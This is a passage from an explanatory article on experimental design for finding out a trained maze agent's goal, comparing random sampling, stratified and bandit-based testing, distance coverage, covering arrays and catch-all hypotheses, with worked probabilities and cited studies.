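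Reserving a similar share of tests, 10%, did not solve the problem for the scientists simulated by Dubova and colleagues, who were trying to build accurate theories. The percentage matters less than the number of tests it provides. Marple and colleagues ran 192 simulations after the initial set in their two-variable problem, so reserving one-eighth gave them 24 tests. In the maze example, 24 random tests would have only a 71% chance of including a door.

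Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests*, prove a similar point for regression. If an experimenter is sure that a relationship is a straight line, the best way to measure its slope is to put half of the tests at each end of the range, but this design cannot detect a curve in between. Wiens showed in 1991 that spreading the tests evenly gives the best worst-case chance of detecting that the formula is wrong. Bischoff and Miller therefore spread a share *r* of the tests evenly and leave the rest at the ends. They prove that this design has exactly *r* times the detection efficiency of one that spreads every test. Spreading 10% of 1,000 tests evenly thus detects a departure about as well as running 100 evenly spread tests alone.

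Reserving one-eighth of the tests loses only about 8% of the information about the slope, because evenly spread tests also provide some. In the maze example, the reserved tests don't help identify the right candidate, but the testers are already almost sure which one it is after three runs in the disagreement region. If they use the other 95% of their budget on 59 random tests where the candidates agree, they lose almost no information about which candidate is right.

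It makes more sense to set the number of random tests first and calculate the percentage from it. Testers can decide what share of deviations they are willing to risk missing, work out how many random tests that requires, and use the remaining tests to choose between the candidate goals. In *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* (2025), Wiens proposes a similar order for regression, in which the experimenter first limits the worst-case bias and then makes the estimates as precise as that limit allows.

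The number of tests needed depends on how much real use falls in the agreement region. Suppose the testers want to be 95% confident that deviations in the region make up no more than 1% of all real use. If 90% of use falls in the region, the agent can deviate in at most 1.1% of that use, and the testers need about 270 tests drawn from it, all without a deviation. If only 10% of use falls in the region, the limit rises to 10%, and about 30 such tests are enough.

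Higher stakes also justify more tests, though the number of tests can grow much more slowly than the stakes. Suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that the agent deviates in 5% of the region, and that missing the deviation would do as much damage as 10,000 tests cost. The next test is worth running as long as its chance of being the first to find the deviation, multiplied by the damage, exceeds its cost. This rule justifies about 76 tests. If the damage were ten times as great, it would justify about 121, only 45 more, because each clean test makes the deviation less likely to exist. But if the higher stakes also mean that the testers must rule out deviations that occupy a tenth as much of the region, they need about ten times as many tests.

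Unexpected behavior may also be more harmful in some parts of the region than in others. Bischoff and Miller's result covers this case too, and the best plan is then to spread the reserved tests in proportion to the harm. If unexpected behavior would be ten times as harmful in 60 of the 600 mazes, those 60 should receive about 53% of the random tests. A clean sample then limits the share of mazes with deviations, weighted by harm, and the other 540 mazes get less scrutiny than they would from an even draw.

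## Spreading tests by groups, distance and combinations of features

Random sampling from the agreement region doesn't use what testers know about its mazes. If they have listed the mazes' features, they can use the list to spread their tests deliberately. A *coverage requirement* is a rule for spreading tests over the situations, regardless of what the candidate goals predict. It might require testers to test every group of similar mazes, to have a tested maze near every untested one, or to try every combination of a few features. Testers who follow any of these rules can find some deviations with far fewer tests than random sampling needs, but only if they are right about what the mazes where the deviation occurs have in common.

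### One test from every group

Suppose the testers divide the 600 mazes where the candidates agree into 20 groups of 30, called *strata*, and run the agent in one random maze from each. If the 30 mazes with doors make up one stratum, the testers are certain to include one of them, and the agent will then go to the door 95% of the time. Twenty random draws from all 600 mazes would include a maze with a door only 64% of the time.

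The advantage disappears if the doors are scattered. If ten strata each contain one maze with a door and the other ten each contain two, the chance of missing every door is (29/30)¹⁰ × (28/30)¹⁰, or about 36%, so the testers have a 64% chance of finding one, no better than with random draws.

In general, if the agent deviates in a share *e*ᵢ of stratum *i*, one test from each of *K* strata misses every deviation with probability

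(1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*_K).

When the strata are equal in size and the overall share is *e*, this product is largest if every stratum has the same share. It then equals (1 − *e*)ᴷ, the chance of missing with *K* random draws. For instance, if doors fill half of each of two strata, testing one maze from each gives a 75% chance of finding a door. Testing one maze from each equal stratum is therefore never worse than drawing the same number at random with repeats allowed, and it is better when deviations are more common in some strata than in others.

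Twenty clean tests from 20 equal strata still show, as before, with 95% confidence that the agent deviates in less than about 14% of the mazes. Testers can claim more only if they have reason to think that deviations follow the boundaries of their strata.

The boundaries matter most when a feature is rare. Suppose only three of the 600 mazes had doors. Random sampling with replacement would need 598 draws for a 95% chance of including one. Testers who had listed "has a door" as a feature could put those three mazes in their own stratum and include one with a single test, even if they didn't know the agent cared about doors. Testers who sorted the mazes by size instead would probably scatter the three mazes across strata and gain nothing.

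When strata differ in size, the results no longer show directly how often the agent deviates. A deviation in a stratum of three mazes affects at most 0.5% of the collection but appears in one of 20 tests. To get an overall rate, testers have to weight each result by its stratum's share of the mazes or of real use.

### Returning to the groups where errors turn up

Testers can also use early results to decide which groups to test next. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of this kind for finding a classifier's *unknown unknowns*, the inputs it gets wrong while reporting high confidence. In one experiment, a classifier was trained to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which every dog was black and no cat was. Color alone separates those pictures, so the classifier could confidently mistake a white dog for a cat. Testers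 can't use its confidence to locate such errors, just as they can't use the candidates' shared prediction to learn about the doors.

The method first sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the choice of group as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing them. After one test in each group, the algorithm always tests the group with the highest value of

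*u* + √(2 log *N* / *n*),

where *u* is the average payoff in that group so far, *n* is the number of tests in it and *N* is the total number of tests. An error pays 1, less a small charge for each test. The first term favors groups that have already produced errors, and the second favors groups with few tests. (The full version gives less weight to older results, because a group's errors run out as testers find them.)

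On all four datasets in the study, the errors were more concentrated in a few of these groups than in random groups of the same sizes, and the entropy of their distribution was 32 to 37% lower. On the cat and dog pictures, with a budget of one test for every five inputs, the whole method beat random choice, a rule that picked the least confident answers, and two rules that picked the pictures least like the training data. Those last two rules needed the training data, which the method did not use. The algorithm often returned to groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were missing from the training data, and seldom to white cats, which were included in it.

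Lakkaraju and colleagues state two assumptions behind the method: the errors bunch together, and the available features are good enough to pick out the bunches. They note that the bandit algorithm cannot beat choosing groups at random if the errors are spread evenly over the groups.

Until the first deviation turns up, the algorithm does little more than ordinary stratified testing. If every test takes the same resources and none has found anything, the average payoff is equal in all groups, so the formula picks the group with the fewest tests. Once testers find a deviation, the formula sends them back to the same group. That helps them learn how far the deviation extends, but it takes tests away from groups that might contain a different one.

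### Rewarding variety among the errors

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, criticized the bandit method for repeatedly finding the same error. They trained a similar classifier without any black cats. Even with the best possible policy, most of the first five errors the bandit found were pictures of similar tabby cats near a cage. The method gives the same reward for another tabby as for the first example of a new kind of mistake.

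They proposed a score that rewards variety:

*U* = Σ *c*(*x*) · max exp(−*d*(*x*, *q*)/*σ*).

The sum runs over all inputs *x*, and the maximum over all errors *q* found so far. *c*(*x*) is the classifier's confidence, *d* is distance, and *σ* sets the distance over which an error counts as informative. Only the nearest known error counts for each input, so a second error right beside the first adds almost nothing. Bansal and Weld's search picks the input with the highest expected gain in this score. On the four datasets, it scored 24 to 46% higher than the bandit method, and on average it reached 60.9% of the score of a similar search given the location of every error in advance.

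Maurer and Bennette (2018) report in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* that a simpler search, which just tests the inputs on which the classifier is least confident, did better still. They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the same four datasets, with 100 tests per search. The simpler search earned a higher coverage score than Bansal and Weld's own method on all four datasets, where Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite.

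Maurer and Bennette's explanation is that the score rewards errors near confident inputs, even if the classifier was not very confident about the errors themselves. Low-confidence errors are easier to find, so a search that collects many of them scores well without finding the serious ones. The usefulness of a high coverage score therefore depends on how coverage is defined.

They also object to counting every error as a discovery. A classifier that reports 65% confidence should be wrong 35% of the time, so an error at that level may just be one of the expected errors. The same applies to the maze agent's stray runs, so testers should score only confirmed deviations. Maurer and Bennette's score gives more credit for errors made with higher confidence and subtracts the average distance from each input to the nearest known error. They report that searches using this score were better at finding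 where the classifier was overconfident.

Neither score helps testers who have found no errors. Bansal and Weld's score stays at zero until someone finds one, whether the testers have run one maze or 599. To find out how well error-free tests cover the region, testers have to measure distances to the tests themselves.

### Leaving no maze far from a test

To spread tests by distance, testers start with any maze, then repeatedly run the maze that is farthest from its nearest earlier test. At each stage, they can record *R*, the largest distance from any maze to its nearest test.

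If all the tests are clean, they rule out deviation at every maze in a *ball* of radius *R* or more, meaning all the mazes within that radius of some central maze. The central maze lies within *R* of a test, so the ball contains that test. The only exception is the small chance that the agent strayed back to the predicted path during the test. The testers don't have to guess the ball's radius in advance, because they can report the *R* they reached.

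The procedure is also close to the most efficient one, because no set of *k* tests could bring the largest distance below half of *R*. After *k* tests, the *k* tested mazes and the one farthest from them make *k* + 1 mazes, all at least *R* apart. For any other choice of *k* tests, two of these mazes must share a nearest test, and at least one of the two is *R*/2 or more away from it.

The number of tests needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, any combination of values can occur, and the distance between two mazes is their largest difference on any feature. To bring *R* down to 0.1, testers need at least 5 tests for one feature, 25 for two, 3,125 for five and about 9.8 million for ten. If the 600 mazes were scattered at random over ten features, they would almost certainly all lie more than 0.1 apart, so the testers would have to run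 all of them.

Testers who run out of budget early will have tested mostly extremes, such as the largest maze and the one with the most walls. Users may rarely build such mazes, and novelty-seeking did poorly in the simulations of Dubova and colleagues. With a small budget, testers learn more about the region from a random sample.

Even a small *R* proves little unless nearby mazes lead to the same behavior. Dasgupta and Freund (2023), in *Active learning using region-based sampling*, designed an algorithm that doesn't assume this. It estimates the majority label in overlapping neighborhoods of many sizes and concentrates on points where these majority labels conflict. But a label can change within an arbitrarily small distance of any point, so it is never certain that the algorithm has finished. The algorithm therefore makes half its queries in the disputed areas and half at random from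 the whole space, a far larger random share than the one-eighth that Marple and colleagues reserved.

The assumption can fail when some mazes have doors. If the testers compare mazes square by square, two mazes that differ only in a one-square door are close together, but the agent runs to the door in one and to the corner in the other. Two mazes with completely different walls and no doors are far apart, even though the agent goes to the corner in both. The mazes with doors don't form a ball under this measure, so spreading tests by distance offers no particular protection.

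### Distances that reflect what an agent wants

Testers could use a neural network to measure the distance between two mazes, for example by comparing the activity each maze produces inside the agent. This would leave out any feature that doesn't affect the network's activity, which is reasonable because that feature can't affect the agent's behavior either. But the network has to respond to walls for the agent to find its way, so two mazes with different walls might look far apart even if the difference has no bearing on the agent's goal.

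Brown and Young estimated similarity from what agents choose. In their model, training an agent on an object *g* gives another object *h* a value proportional to

*h* · *M* · *g*,

where *g* and *h* list the colors and shapes of the two objects, and the matrix *M* records how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. (The formula assumes an agent with no preferences before training.) They fitted the matrix to the choices of 298 agents.

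With their fitted numbers, an agent trained on a red cross values a black cross at about 69% of the red cross and a red diamond at only about 29%, so shape matters much more than color to these agents. A plain count of differing features would put both objects at the same distance from the red cross, because each differs from it in one feature. A distance measure can reflect how much each feature matters to a goal, at least when testers fit it to choices.

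Fitting such a measure takes a lot of testing, so it is useful mainly if it also works for agents it was not fitted to. There is some evidence that it does. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents with one stage of training, its predictions of the choices of agents with two stages had about half the error of a uniform guess. However, all of these agents used the same kind of image-processing network, and earlier research had found that such networks tend to rely on shape.

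A more basic problem is that a distance measure can't include a feature that nobody recorded. In *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2022) urge social scientists to map every way an experiment could vary and then sample from the map. They warn that two experiments at the same point may give different results because the map lacks an important dimension, and that two experiments far apart may give the same result because the dimensions separating them don't matter. They suggest correcting the map as results come in. This is hard in an agreement region where every test so far has been clean, because identical behavior across the tests gives no clue to which features matter.

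### Covering every pair of features

Testing every combination also becomes infeasible when the list of features is long. As Almaatouq and colleagues point out, 8 yes/no features give 256 possible experiments, 20 give over a million and 30 give over a billion. Testers can avoid this growth if they assume that only a few features at a time cause a deviation.

A *covering array* is a list of tests that includes every combination of values for every small set of features. An array of strength 2 does this for every pair of features. For "has a door" and "has a dark floor", it includes at least one maze with both, one with neither, and one with each alone. An array of strength 3 covers all eight combinations for any three such features.

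Ten yes/no features give 1,024 combinations. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) reports that 6 tests are enough to cover every pair of values, 12 to cover every triple and 24 to cover every set of four. The table shows an array of 6 tests, built by a method the survey describes. Each column is a feature, and 1 means the maze has it.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
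|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first test leaves out every feature, which covers "neither" for all pairs. In the other five tests, each feature appears three times, and no two features appear in the same three tests. Any two features then appear together at least once, because three and three are more than five. Each also appears at least once without the other. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so the method covers ten features.

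The number of tests grows very slowly with the number of features. The smallest array that covers every pair among *k* yes/no features has *N* tests, where *N* is the smallest number for which the binomial coefficient C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) is at least *k*. This gives 10 tests for 100 features and 14 for 1,000. No such formula is known for triples, and exact answers can be very hard to find. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved that covering every triple among 17 to 20 features takes 18 tests. They needed a computer search of almost 512 days to rule out 17 tests.

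If the maze testers had put doors on their list, the array would easily have revealed the deviation, because half of its tests would have had doors, compared with only 5% of the 600 mazes. The testers may have to build the mazes for the array, since a collection will not always contain the combinations they need. They also have to keep the cheese in the corner so that the mazes stay in the agreement region.

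The array needs moderately fewer tests than random combinations to include any one trigger, and far fewer to include all of them. If the agent deviates whenever a maze has both a door and a dark floor, the array is certain to include such a maze, while 6 random combinations have an 82% chance of including one and 11 have a 95% chance. The array also covers all 180 possible settings of two features, of which 6 random combinations would miss about 32 on average.

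An ordinary mistake can still hide a deviation that appears in only one test of an array, so testers should repeat each test a few times. Once they confirm a deviation, they can change features one at a time to find which features cause it.

### How many conditions trigger a failure

Software testers use covering arrays because records of past failures suggest that most failures involve only a few conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analyzed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data to find how many conditions had to hold at once before a failure appeared. They compared the results with earlier studies.

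One of those studies covered recalls of medical devices. In the 109 cases with enough detail, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw took four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of failures. No failure in any of the systems needed more than six conditions.

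Testing every pair of input values was less reliable for the system that most resembles an AI agent, software that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help. In NASA's tests, this method found over 80% of the flaws that made the software's plans incorrect or kept it from finding a plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the *interaction rule* and recommends covering every combination of four to six factors, while noting that this does not guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". The recommendation is practical for ten yes/no features, since the smallest array that covers every set of six has between 96 and 116 tests, according to Lawrence and colleagues.

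The number of tests needed rises quickly when features have more than two values. For a system with 20 inputs and 10 possible values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of values for any four inputs would take about 20,000 tests. They also warn that the approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events. This could be a serious gap when testing an agent whose behavior depends on what it did earlier in the same run.

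No comparable count is known for the goals of trained agents, and the software figures may not carry over to them. Programmers usually write conditions with a few variables, but a neural network can add up weak influences from many features and change its behavior when the total passes a threshold.

Suppose the agent deviates whenever at least eight of the ten features are present, which is the case in 56 of the 1,024 combinations, or 5.5%. No test in the array above has more than six features present, so the array would miss the deviation. Testers who ran 54 random combinations would have a 95% chance of finding it.

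Testers can make the array less predictable by tossing a coin for each feature and swapping its 0s and 1s if the coin lands heads. Each test is then a random combination, but the six together still cover every pair because, as Lawrence and colleagues note, swapping the values in a column doesn't change the coverage. The randomized array has a 33% chance of including a maze with eight or more features, compared with 29% for six independent random combinations. As with a random list, testers should toss the coins again for each new version of the agent.

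### Testing every pair of objects

When the list of situations is short enough, testers can run all of them, as Brown and Young did with their 276 pairs of objects. They trained their agents on crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings in black, red or blue. The tests added green objects and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Each agent did 100 runs for each pair, or 27,600 in all. Each run used a newly generated maze, so every pair was in effect a stratum with a random sample of 100 mazes.

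The agents' preferences were mostly consistent across objects. They did not behave erratically around unfamiliar objects or want only the last object that their training rewarded. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.73% of the time.

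The tests also revealed several less obvious patterns:

- Agents usually cared more about an object's shape than its color. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the weakest.
- Preferences from early training persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds.
- An existing preference could block a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly but cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.
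- Training on one feature sometimes raised or lowered the value of a different one.
- If the objects in two training stages shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences.

Testing by disagreement could easily have missed that old preferences persisted. Testers of the agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross might have listed two candidate goals, "reach the blue diamond" and "reach the red cross". These goals make no prediction about the 231 of 276 pairs that contain neither object. The testers would have had no reason to run those pairs, so they would never have seen the agent choose between, say, a blue ring and a black ring.

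Running all 276 pairs was partly redundant, because the scores predicted most held-out pairs correctly. Testing an agent on three-quarters of the pairs would have given much the same overall picture. But the predictions were wrong for about one held-out pair in ten, and Brown and Young could measure this only because they had also run those pairs.

The tests were exhaustive only for pairs of the 24 listed objects. A third object might change an agent's preference between two others, and testing all 2,024 groups of three 100 times each would take 202,400 runs per agent. The mazes were also all the same size and had no doors or other special features, so an agent with the goal of reaching doors could have completed all 27,600 runs without showing it. Even for the tested pairs, an outcome that never occurred in 100 runs could still have a true frequency as high as 3%.

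### Choosing between the requirements

Testers can combine these rules. They might use a covering array to set the ten features they consider most important, then draw the rest of each maze at random. If the deviation depends on one or two of those ten features, the array will include the values that trigger it. If it depends on something else, the random draws may still trigger it. The table assumes that the agent always deviates in the right kind of maze.

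| Requirement | Number of tests | Deviations it is certain to find | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random test from each group | 20, for 600 mazes in 20 groups | those that fill a whole group | the groups match whatever causes the deviation |
| No maze farther than 0.1 from a test | at least 25 for two features, about 9.8 million for ten | those that fill a ball of radius 0.1 | nearby mazes lead to the same behavior |
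| Every pair of feature values | 6, for ten yes/no features | those that depend on one or two listed features | the testers have listed those features |
| Every triple of feature values | 12, for ten yes/no features | those that depend on up to three listed features | the testers have listed those features |
| Every pair of listed objects | 276 | those that depend only on which two objects are present | nothing else about the maze matters |
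| Random draws, for comparison | 59 | none, but a 95% chance of finding any that affect 5% of mazes | the sample represents real use |

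## Adding candidate goals until the predictions differ

Coverage requirements can require testers to test situations in the agreement region, even though every candidate goal predicts the same behavior there. Testers can also add a candidate goal that predicts different behavior in some of those situations, which gives tests of those situations a positive expected information gain.

Better tests alone cannot make up for a missing candidate. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split a model's average squared error into three terms:

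E[(*b* − *f*)²] + E[(*c* − *b*)²] + 2E[(*b* − *f*)(*c* − *b*)].

Here *f* is the truth, *b* is the best model on the experimenter's list, and *c* is the model the experimenter ends up with. Good tests bring *c* closer to *b* but don't change the first term, which depends only on the list. In the maze example, "reach the top-right corner" is the better of the two candidates and is still wrong in the 30 mazes with doors.

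### New candidates that survive the early tests

Suppose the testers add the agent's true goal, "go to a door if there is one, otherwise to the corner", and give all three candidates equal weight. The expected information from a maze with a door is now 0.65 bits, the same as from one of the 400 mazes where the original candidates differ. If the testers start with one of the 400 and the agent goes to the corner, this counts against "reach the cheese" but not against the new candidate. Another of the 400 would then give an expected 0.09 bits and a maze with a door 0.71 bits, so the testers choose a maze with a door next. If the agent goes to the door, the new candidate's probability rises to 95%.

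The similar candidate "go to a door if there is one, otherwise to the cheese" did not help earlier, because the first runs to the corner counted against it too. Testers who think of a new feature should therefore combine it with every remaining candidate. Doing this after a few runs saves effort because fewer candidates are left. If they have listed ten features and only "reach the corner" remains, they need ten new goals of the form "go to this feature if there is one, otherwise to the corner".

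Such a goal can influence the choice of tests even if the testers think it unlikely. With a weight of 1%, the door goal makes a maze with a door worth 0.037 bits. The philosopher Abner Shimony argued for a similar principle in science, which he called the *tempering condition*. He restates it in *Vindication* as the principle that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with a high enough probability to have a chance of being accepted at the end of the investigation.

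### Ways to generate candidates

Testers can add candidates systematically by making goals conditional or by varying which property of the target matters. For example, an agent trained to reach yellow cheese in a corner might be pursuing cheese, yellow objects, corners, or the square farthest from its starting point. Each becomes a candidate once the testers specify what the agent does when several squares qualify or none does.

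Shimony notes that nobody has found strict rules for proposing hypotheses, but that experience has taught some useful habits, such as immersing oneself in the subject and looking for analogies. For a trained agent, that could mean watching many training levels and asking what else was true whenever the agent earned a reward. In a new setting, testers can also try goals suggested by other agents, such as reaching the end wall in the coin game or favoring shape over color, a preference that Brown and Young measured.

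Several teams can work separately. If each of five teams has a 20% chance of thinking of doors, and their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one does is 67%. If they all work from the same briefing, so that either every team thinks of doors or none does, the chance is still 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that participants with different values and assumptions best serve objectivity in science.

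Testers can use language models to suggest hundreds of candidates with little effort. Few of the suggestions need to be right, because a wrong one adds only the work of deriving its predictions and perhaps running a few tests. But repeated answers from one model may be as similar as answers from teams given the same briefing. Testers can try to reduce the overlap by using different models and by giving some of them the list of features without the existing candidates, which could influence their answers.

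The number of candidates is a poor measure of progress. If 50 candidate goals all name a square to reach and ignore doors, each predicts the same run whether or not the maze has a door. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of such a shared assumption in a 1962 discussion reprinted in *G.A. Barnard* (2015). Allowing every temperature as an answer to "What is the melting point of californium?" still leaves out the possibility that californium turns directly into gas or softens gradually like glass. "Which square is the agent trying to reach?" likewise leaves out goals such as avoiding dark floors.

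A better measure is how many mazes each new candidate removes from the agreement region. The first door goal removes 30 of the 600, while a second goal that makes the same predictions about doors removes none. If the last 20 suggestions have removed no mazes, the testers may have run out of plausible goals, or everyone making suggestions may be overlooking the same goals.

### One catch-all for all the mazes

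A *catch-all hypothesis* is an added hypothesis that the agent has some unlisted goal. To calculate the information gain, testers have to give it a weight and predictions. Suppose they give it a weight of 5% and split the other 95% evenly between "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner". Because they don't know what the unlisted goal is, they have the catch-all predict a 50% chance that the agent goes to the corner in every maze.

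A run in a maze where the two candidates agree now yields an expected 0.053 bits, because both candidates give the corner a 95% probability and the catch-all gives it 50%. A run in a maze where they differ yields an expected 0.68 bits, so the testers start with those mazes. The table shows what happens if every run ends in the corner.

| Runs so far, all in mazes where the candidates differ | Weight of the catch-all | Gain where the candidates differ | Gain where they agree |
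|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.68 bits | 0.053 bits |
| 1 | 5% | 0.19 bits | 0.053 bits |
| 2 | 2.8% | 0.041 bits | 0.032 bits |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.018 bits | 0.017 bits |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.0002 bits | 0.0002 bits |

The mazes where the candidates differ rank highest throughout, although their lead is tiny after three runs. The catch-all delays the end of testing, because "reach the corner" now takes eight runs to pass 99.9% instead of three. If the testers treated the near-tie after the third run as a tie and drew the last five mazes from all 1,000, they would have a 14% chance of drawing at least one with a door.

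After ten runs, the weight of the catch-all is about 0.02% and no maze seems worth testing. The testers have treated good predictions in one part of the collection as evidence about all of it. If they then tested a maze with a door and the agent went to the door, the weight would rise only to 0.17%. The catch-all would need four such runs to become more likely than "reach the corner".

### A separate catch-all for each group

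The testers can fix this by dividing the 600 mazes into 20 groups of 30, as before, and giving each group its own catch-all. Each catch-all has a 1% chance of being true, independently of the others and of whether the agent's usual goal is the cheese or the corner. It predicts a 50% chance that the agent goes to the corner in that group and the agent's usual behavior everywhere else, so runs in other groups cannot change its weight.

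The first test in a group would gain 0.012 bits, whenever it is run. The testers still use their first two runs on mazes where the candidate goals predict different behavior, gaining 0.71 and 0.17 bits. A third run in those mazes would gain only 0.010 bits, so they use the next 20 runs to test each of the 20 groups once. If the agent goes to the corner in one group, a second test there would gain only 0.006 bits, so the testers try every other group before returning to it.

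In this case, choosing tests by information gain produces the same plan as taking one test from every group. It has the same weakness when the doors are scattered across the groups.

A surprising result now has more effect. One run to a door raises the probability of the catch-all for that group from 1% to 9%. Another test in the group is then worth 0.089 bits of information, so the testers return to that group immediately. A second run to a door raises the probability to 50%, and a third raises it to 91%. The testers should repeat the same maze first, because a neighboring maze may have no door.

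### Weights and groups as coverage decisions

These results depend heavily on the chosen weight. If each catch-all had a weight of 0.8% instead of 1%, a test in an untested group would provide 0.0094 bits, slightly less than a third run in a maze where the candidates differ, so the testers would do the third run first. "Reach the corner" would then rise above 99.9%, and if the testers stopped there, they would have tested none of the 20 groups.

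If the testers instead continue until no test is expected to provide more than 0.001 bits of information, and every run ends in the corner, the weight determines how many tests each group receives.

| Starting weight of each catch-all | Tests per group | Tests in all 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 4 | 80 |
| 10% | 8 | 160 |

The number of groups also matters. If all 600 mazes were in one group and the weight were 1%, the search would end after four runs to the corner, and four random mazes have only a 19% chance of including one with a door. Even with a weight of 20%, the search would end after nine runs, which would raise that chance to only 37%. With 80 tests spread over 20 groups, it would be at least 98%.

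The testers set a coverage requirement when they choose the groups and weights, because those choices determine how the tests are spread. Expressing the requirement in probabilities lets them compare these tests with others on one scale and adjust the plan after a surprise. But the information gain isn't an independent reason to test each group four times. Testers who want a particular level of coverage should decide on it first and then check that their weights produce it.

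Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2025), in *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, similarly separate choosing tests from interpreting them. They choose an experiment using a flexible *designer distribution*, which they never fit to the results. In one example, an experimenter wants to describe a relationship with a simple curve, but the designer distribution gives each distinct test condition its own average result. It is useless for learning the curve but likely to be closer to the truth than the curve is. Maze testers could likewise use the catch-alls to choose mazes, then leave the catch-alls out when reporting the odds between the cheese and the corner. But giving every maze its own catch-all would lead them to test all 600 mazes.

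Tang and colleagues build coverage into the selection rule more directly. Their upper limit on a model's error is multiplied by the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often the experimenter selects it. Like the bound by Beygelzimer and colleagues, it therefore holds only if every situation has some chance of selection. Their rule adds one term for how well the tests represent real use and another that favors tests likely to counteract the model's existing error. In their experiments, the combined rule did better than rules based on information, representativeness or both.

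### Rewarding tests that could expose a failing model

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, propose a measure of how well an experiment could reveal that a model is wrong. They call it *Expected Discriminatory Information*:

EDI = Σ *p*\*(*y*) log₂ [*p*\*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over possible results, *p* gives the current model's predictions and *p*\* those of the true model. It is the expected logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same result. A high value means that the result would probably count strongly against the current model if the other one were true.

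If the current model is "reach the corner" and the true one is "go to a door if there is one, otherwise to the corner", the measure is 3.8 bits in each of the 30 mazes with doors and zero in the other 970, so it identifies exactly the right mazes. But this calculation requires already having a description of the true goal. If the vague catch-all is used instead, the measure is 1.2 bits in every maze and gives no reason to prefer the mazes with doors.

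The measure also explains the earlier gains. When the testers are nearly sure of the current model, the expected information gain from one unlikely alternative is roughly its weight multiplied by this measure. At a weight of 1%, the catch-all gives 0.012 bits and the door goal almost 0.04. A precise candidate therefore gives about three times as much information as a vague one of the same weight, but only in the mazes where it predicts something unusual. Catanach and Das leave out the weight, so their measure doesn't shrink as testers become more confident in the current model.

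Experimenters don't know the true model when they plan a test, so Catanach and Das average the measure over a range of possible alternatives. They demonstrate this with a weight attached to springs. The current model has one weight, but the true system has a second, hidden one, held by a spring of unknown stiffness. If that spring is very stiff, the second weight barely moves and is hard to detect with any sensor. They average over a range of stiffnesses and compare sensors that measure different mixtures of the first weight's position and speed. A sensor that measures speed alone gives the most information about the first weight's motion. One that also measures some position gives less of that information but makes the second weight easier to detect.

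In the mazes, testers could average over ten equally likely exceptions, each of which sends the agent to a different feature when that feature is present. If they record only whether the agent reaches the corner, each of these ten features adds about 0.38 bits when it is in a maze, and any other feature adds nothing. A maze with three of the ten scores 1.1 bits, so mazes that combine more of these features score higher.

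Testers can look for signs of a wrong model without describing an alternative. As data accumulate, ordinary Bayesian updating settles on a single "least bad" option even when every option is wrong. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the resulting predictions with those of a second method, whose predictions stay uncertain if no single option fits. A large difference is evidence that the model is wrong. But this check depends on results that testers already have. "Reach the corner" fits every run in the 400 mazes, so the check would have nothing to detect until someone tested a maze with a door.

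### The catch-all in philosophy

The 50% prediction makes the calculations possible, but it is hard to justify. In the exchange reprinted in *G.A. Barnard*, Savage proposed completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". He admitted that its predictions would be vague, but thought the method workable if "something else" was rather improbable. The statistician George Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". He said that nobody knows it, and that nothing can be calculated without well-defined hypotheses.

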